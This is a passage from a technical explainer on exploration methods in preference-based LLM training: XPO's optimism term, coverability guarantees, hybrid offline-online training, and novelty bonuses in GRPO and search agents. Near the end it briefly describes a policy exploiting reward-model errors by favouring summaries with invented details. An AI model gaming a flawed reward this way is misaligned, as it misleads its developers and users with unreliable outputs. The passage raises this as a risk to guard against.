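After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy scores best, which may not be the latest one.

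The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model wrote. To see why this counts as optimism, we can rearrange the formula that connects the best policy to the reward:

$$\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

The left side is the maximum score that any policy can reach on this prompt. The reward and reference probability of $\tilde y$ are fixed, so a policy that gives $\tilde y$ a lower probability implies a higher maximum score. With beta at 0.1, halving the probability of $\tilde y$ raises the implied maximum by about 0.07.

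In the two-response problem, the reference model nearly always generates the worse response. XPO's new term favours the policy that generates this response less often, even when the labels are uninformative. XPO therefore usually switches to the best policy after one round, while online DPO may take thousands of rounds.

Optimism can also favour a bad response. In the earlier four-response example, the labels covered neither C, the best response, nor D, the worst. Under XPO's new term, a policy that favours either C or D scores better than one that mostly gives A and B, but the term doesn't show which of C and D is better. If the policy produces D, D will usually lose to the reference model's responses when the new pairs are labelled.

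The weight $\alpha$ determines how much evidence it takes to correct an overly optimistic guess about a response. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 in the two-response problem and the rare response is actually 0.5 worse than the common one. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the labels soon outweigh the bonus. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.013, the bonus grows faster than the evidence against the rare response, and the policy keeps giving that response indefinitely.

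Offline training has no later labels to correct a bad guess, so the methods described earlier are pessimistic about poorly covered responses. Xie and colleagues mention an offline method from the same period that uses a similar term with the opposite sign.

The reference model's response in each pair also matters. According to Xie and colleagues, XPO can stop exploring if the current policy generates both responses, even when the reference model covers the good ones well. One likely reason is that once the policy has settled on a single response, every pair would compare that response with itself.

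### The guarantee and its conditions

The theory measures coverage by the best possible data source instead of the reference model. This measure, called coverability, is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{x,\,y,\,\pi}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses and $\pi$ any policy the learner might choose. In the two-response problem, a source that gives each response half the time keeps the ratio at 2 or less. With the reference model as the source and beta at 0.01, the ratio can reach about 268,000.

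After $T$ labelled pairs, XPO's shortfall is at most of the order of

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithms. Here $R$ is the range of the rewards, $V$ limits the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The number of pairs needed no longer grows exponentially as beta shrinks. XPO doesn't need a new policy after every pair either. With large batches, the number of updates grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall.

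The guarantee is of little use unless the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small. If the candidates include every possible policy, $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals the number of possible responses, which for long texts is too large to be useful, like the global coverage number discussed earlier. It can be much smaller if the candidate policies are similar to one another, but it is hard to calculate for a large language model.

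The range of rewards also matters, because the factor $e^{2R}$ grows from about 7 when rewards span 1 to about 22,000 when they span 5. Xie and colleagues regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, in which one response can win so consistently that the labels give little information about the size of the reward gap.

The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the best policy and minimise the XPO loss exactly. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as beta approaches zero, where XPO should have its greatest advantage over online DPO.

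### A preliminary experiment

The 2024 version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* includes an experiment that Xie and colleagues call preliminary. They started from the SFT version of Llama-3-8B used in *RLHF Workflow* and ran three rounds of iterative DPO, with and without the XPO term, using labels from a preference model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
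|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, one round | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, one round | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| *RLHF Workflow*'s final model | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

After three rounds, XPO was ahead by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, 2.3 on Arena-Hard and 3.0 on school maths, but 2.1 points behind on TruthfulQA. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move the chat scores by 3 to 4 points, so its lead on those tests may be chance.

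The experiment also differs from the theory. The current policy wrote both responses in each pair, the arrangement Xie and colleagues warn against. The weight of the optimism term was tiny in the first two rounds and zero in the third, so the third round was ordinary DPO on pairs from a policy that had trained with the term. Beta was 0.1, above the largest value the failure result covers.

*RLHF Workflow* used a simpler form of exploration than XPO, sampling eight responses per prompt and training its final model on the best and worst. This required generating four times as many responses as XPO. The model did better than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 and school maths but worse on Arena-Hard, so it is unclear whether optimistic exploration finds anything that a larger sample would miss.

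### SELM, VPO and the use of stored pairs

Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) and Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), two methods similar to XPO, appeared in the same week as it did. According to Xie and colleagues, both methods add an exploration bonus to DPO, and both papers report better results with it. They say that SELM has no guarantee on the number of labels it needs, and that VPO's guarantee covers only linear reward models and depends exponentially on the strength of the KL penalty. This is a rival's account, and it concerns the proofs more than how well the methods work in practice.

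Rare responses can also come from a stored dataset that already contains them. In the two-response problem with beta at 0.01, online DPO might sample 134,000 pairs without drawing the better response. With a stored dataset of 250 comparisons between the two responses, DPO would produce the right policy about 98% of the time.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains on both stored and newly collected pairs, with an optimism term like XPO's. (The method is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO, despite the similar name.) In each round, it collects one newly labelled pair, draws a batch of pairs from the stored dataset, and trains on these and all the earlier online pairs. The stored pairs already provide information about some responses, so the new labels can go towards responses that the dataset does not cover.

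Bose and colleagues claim that combining a stored dataset with online training can greatly reduce the number of online labels needed, even when the dataset alone would produce an arbitrarily bad policy. For example, a dataset might show that 90 of 100 kinds of answer are poor without including the best one. An offline learner could still choose badly among the other ten, but an online learner would have only those ten left to try. They prove that in a linear model, the combination can beat the theoretical limits of purely offline and purely online training. Stored pairs help very little if they only repeat comparisons that online training would soon collect anyway.

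### Novelty bonuses on tasks with checkable answers

XPO, SELM, VPO and the method from Bose and colleagues all learn from preferences. Some newer tests of exploration use tasks where a program can check each answer, which makes it easier to tell whether exploration has found something useful.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's own internal features. They average the last layer's hidden vectors over a response to get a single vector $h$. Its novelty compared with earlier responses is

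$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h,$$

where the $h_j$ are the earlier responses' vectors and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The formula is close to Song and colleagues' feature-based measure of coverage. If $\lambda$ is 1 and ten earlier responses all have the vector (1, 0), another response with that vector has a novelty of 0.09, while one with the vector (0, 1) has a novelty of 1.

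In their main training experiment, Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to the reward in GRPO, calculating it by comparing each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a maths competition. The model trained with the bonus was as likely to find at least one correct answer in 80 attempts per question as the ordinary GRPO model was in 256.

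Ordinary GRPO improved results when the model had only a few attempts, but with many attempts the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The novelty bonus prevented this loss but slightly lowered accuracy when attempts were few. The bonus may therefore be very useful to a developer who can check hundreds of answers, but may not help a user who wants only one.

The exploratory model's responses were also less likely under the original model than those from ordinary GRPO. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that training did more than reinforce the original model's existing behaviour. But a response can be unlikely because of its wording alone, so the success rate over many attempts is better evidence.

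They also used novelty, without any training, to choose which answers from a large pool to check. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking at least 50% more efficient on four maths and coding tasks. For protein sequences, it reduced the average number checked before finding a plausible one from 240 to about 7, although they judged plausibility with two computed scores instead of laboratory tests.

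The same approach could suit preference data, because generating 100 responses is usually much cheaper than having people compare them all. Asghari and colleagues' method, described earlier, similarly chose which pairs to label by how uncertain its reward model was. In Tuyls and colleagues' experiments, however, some weak models did worse when responses were chosen by novelty than when they were chosen at random, probably because the models' internal features were less informative. Choosing by novelty also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, and they suspect that incoherent text counted as novel.

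### A novelty bonus that did not help

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, got a less favourable result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool. The hardest questions required two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. One version used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Another added a 0.1 bonus when the agent retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved.

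The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. Gains and losses are relative to the untrained model.

| Training | Solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | – | – |
| GRPO | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| GRPO with novelty bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |
| SFT on expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do. Passive exploration may have been enough because the agent could learn a strategy on questions where the strategy sometimes worked, then apply it to questions where the agent had almost never succeeded. The proofs about online DPO exclude this kind of transfer.

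The differences are small, though, and 64 attempts do not show whether a model can ever solve a problem. A model that succeeds one time in 100 has a 53% chance of failing all 64. Two runs of the same untrained model could therefore differ by several questions. The results give little reason to prefer the bonus, but they don't show that it did harm.

The bonus may also have rewarded the wrong kind of variety. Each question came with only ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, so an unusual set of paragraphs would often include irrelevant ones. The agents' searches were also varied already. In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model used about 40 different sequences of searches and the GRPO model about 45. Zhai and colleagues found that the GRPO model's successful attempts differed from the untrained model's usual behaviour more in how they reasoned about the paragraphs than in what they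 searched for, and the bonus did not reward new reasoning.

### What novelty costs in labels and bad outputs

Deliberate exploration uses labels to test guesses, most of which may be wrong. Suppose there are 100 untested kinds of answer, and only one is better than what the policy already writes. Finding it by testing one kind at a time takes about 50 attempts on average. If its reward is 0.5 higher, it wins only 62% of comparisons, so each attempt may need dozens of labels. At 40 labels per attempt, the search would take about 2,000 labels.

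Whether deliberate exploration is worthwhile depends on how rare the good answer is. If the policy gives it one time in 100,000, passive sampling needs about 50,000 pairs on average to produce it once. At one time in 100, the answer should appear within the first 50 pairs or so, and exploring deliberately would mostly waste labels.

The policy also writes more bad responses while it explores. This does little harm if the responses stay inside a training system, but it can be harmful if real users see them, or if the policy is an agent that can send messages or spend money.

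Exploration is riskier when the reward model is unreliable. In the earlier example, the reward model gave overly high scores to rare summaries with invented details. A novelty bonus could help the policy find these summaries quickly, and training on their scores would then make them more common. Checking answers with a program avoids much of this problem, but Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to explore without such checks while preventing the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

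When learning from preferences, it is safer to use novelty to choose which responses to send to an outside judge than to add it to the policy's reward. The judge then sees unusual responses more often, but the policy is rewarded for them only if the judge prefers them. The judge still has to recognise a good response of an unfamiliar kind. For a new proof, a single label could take an expert hours.
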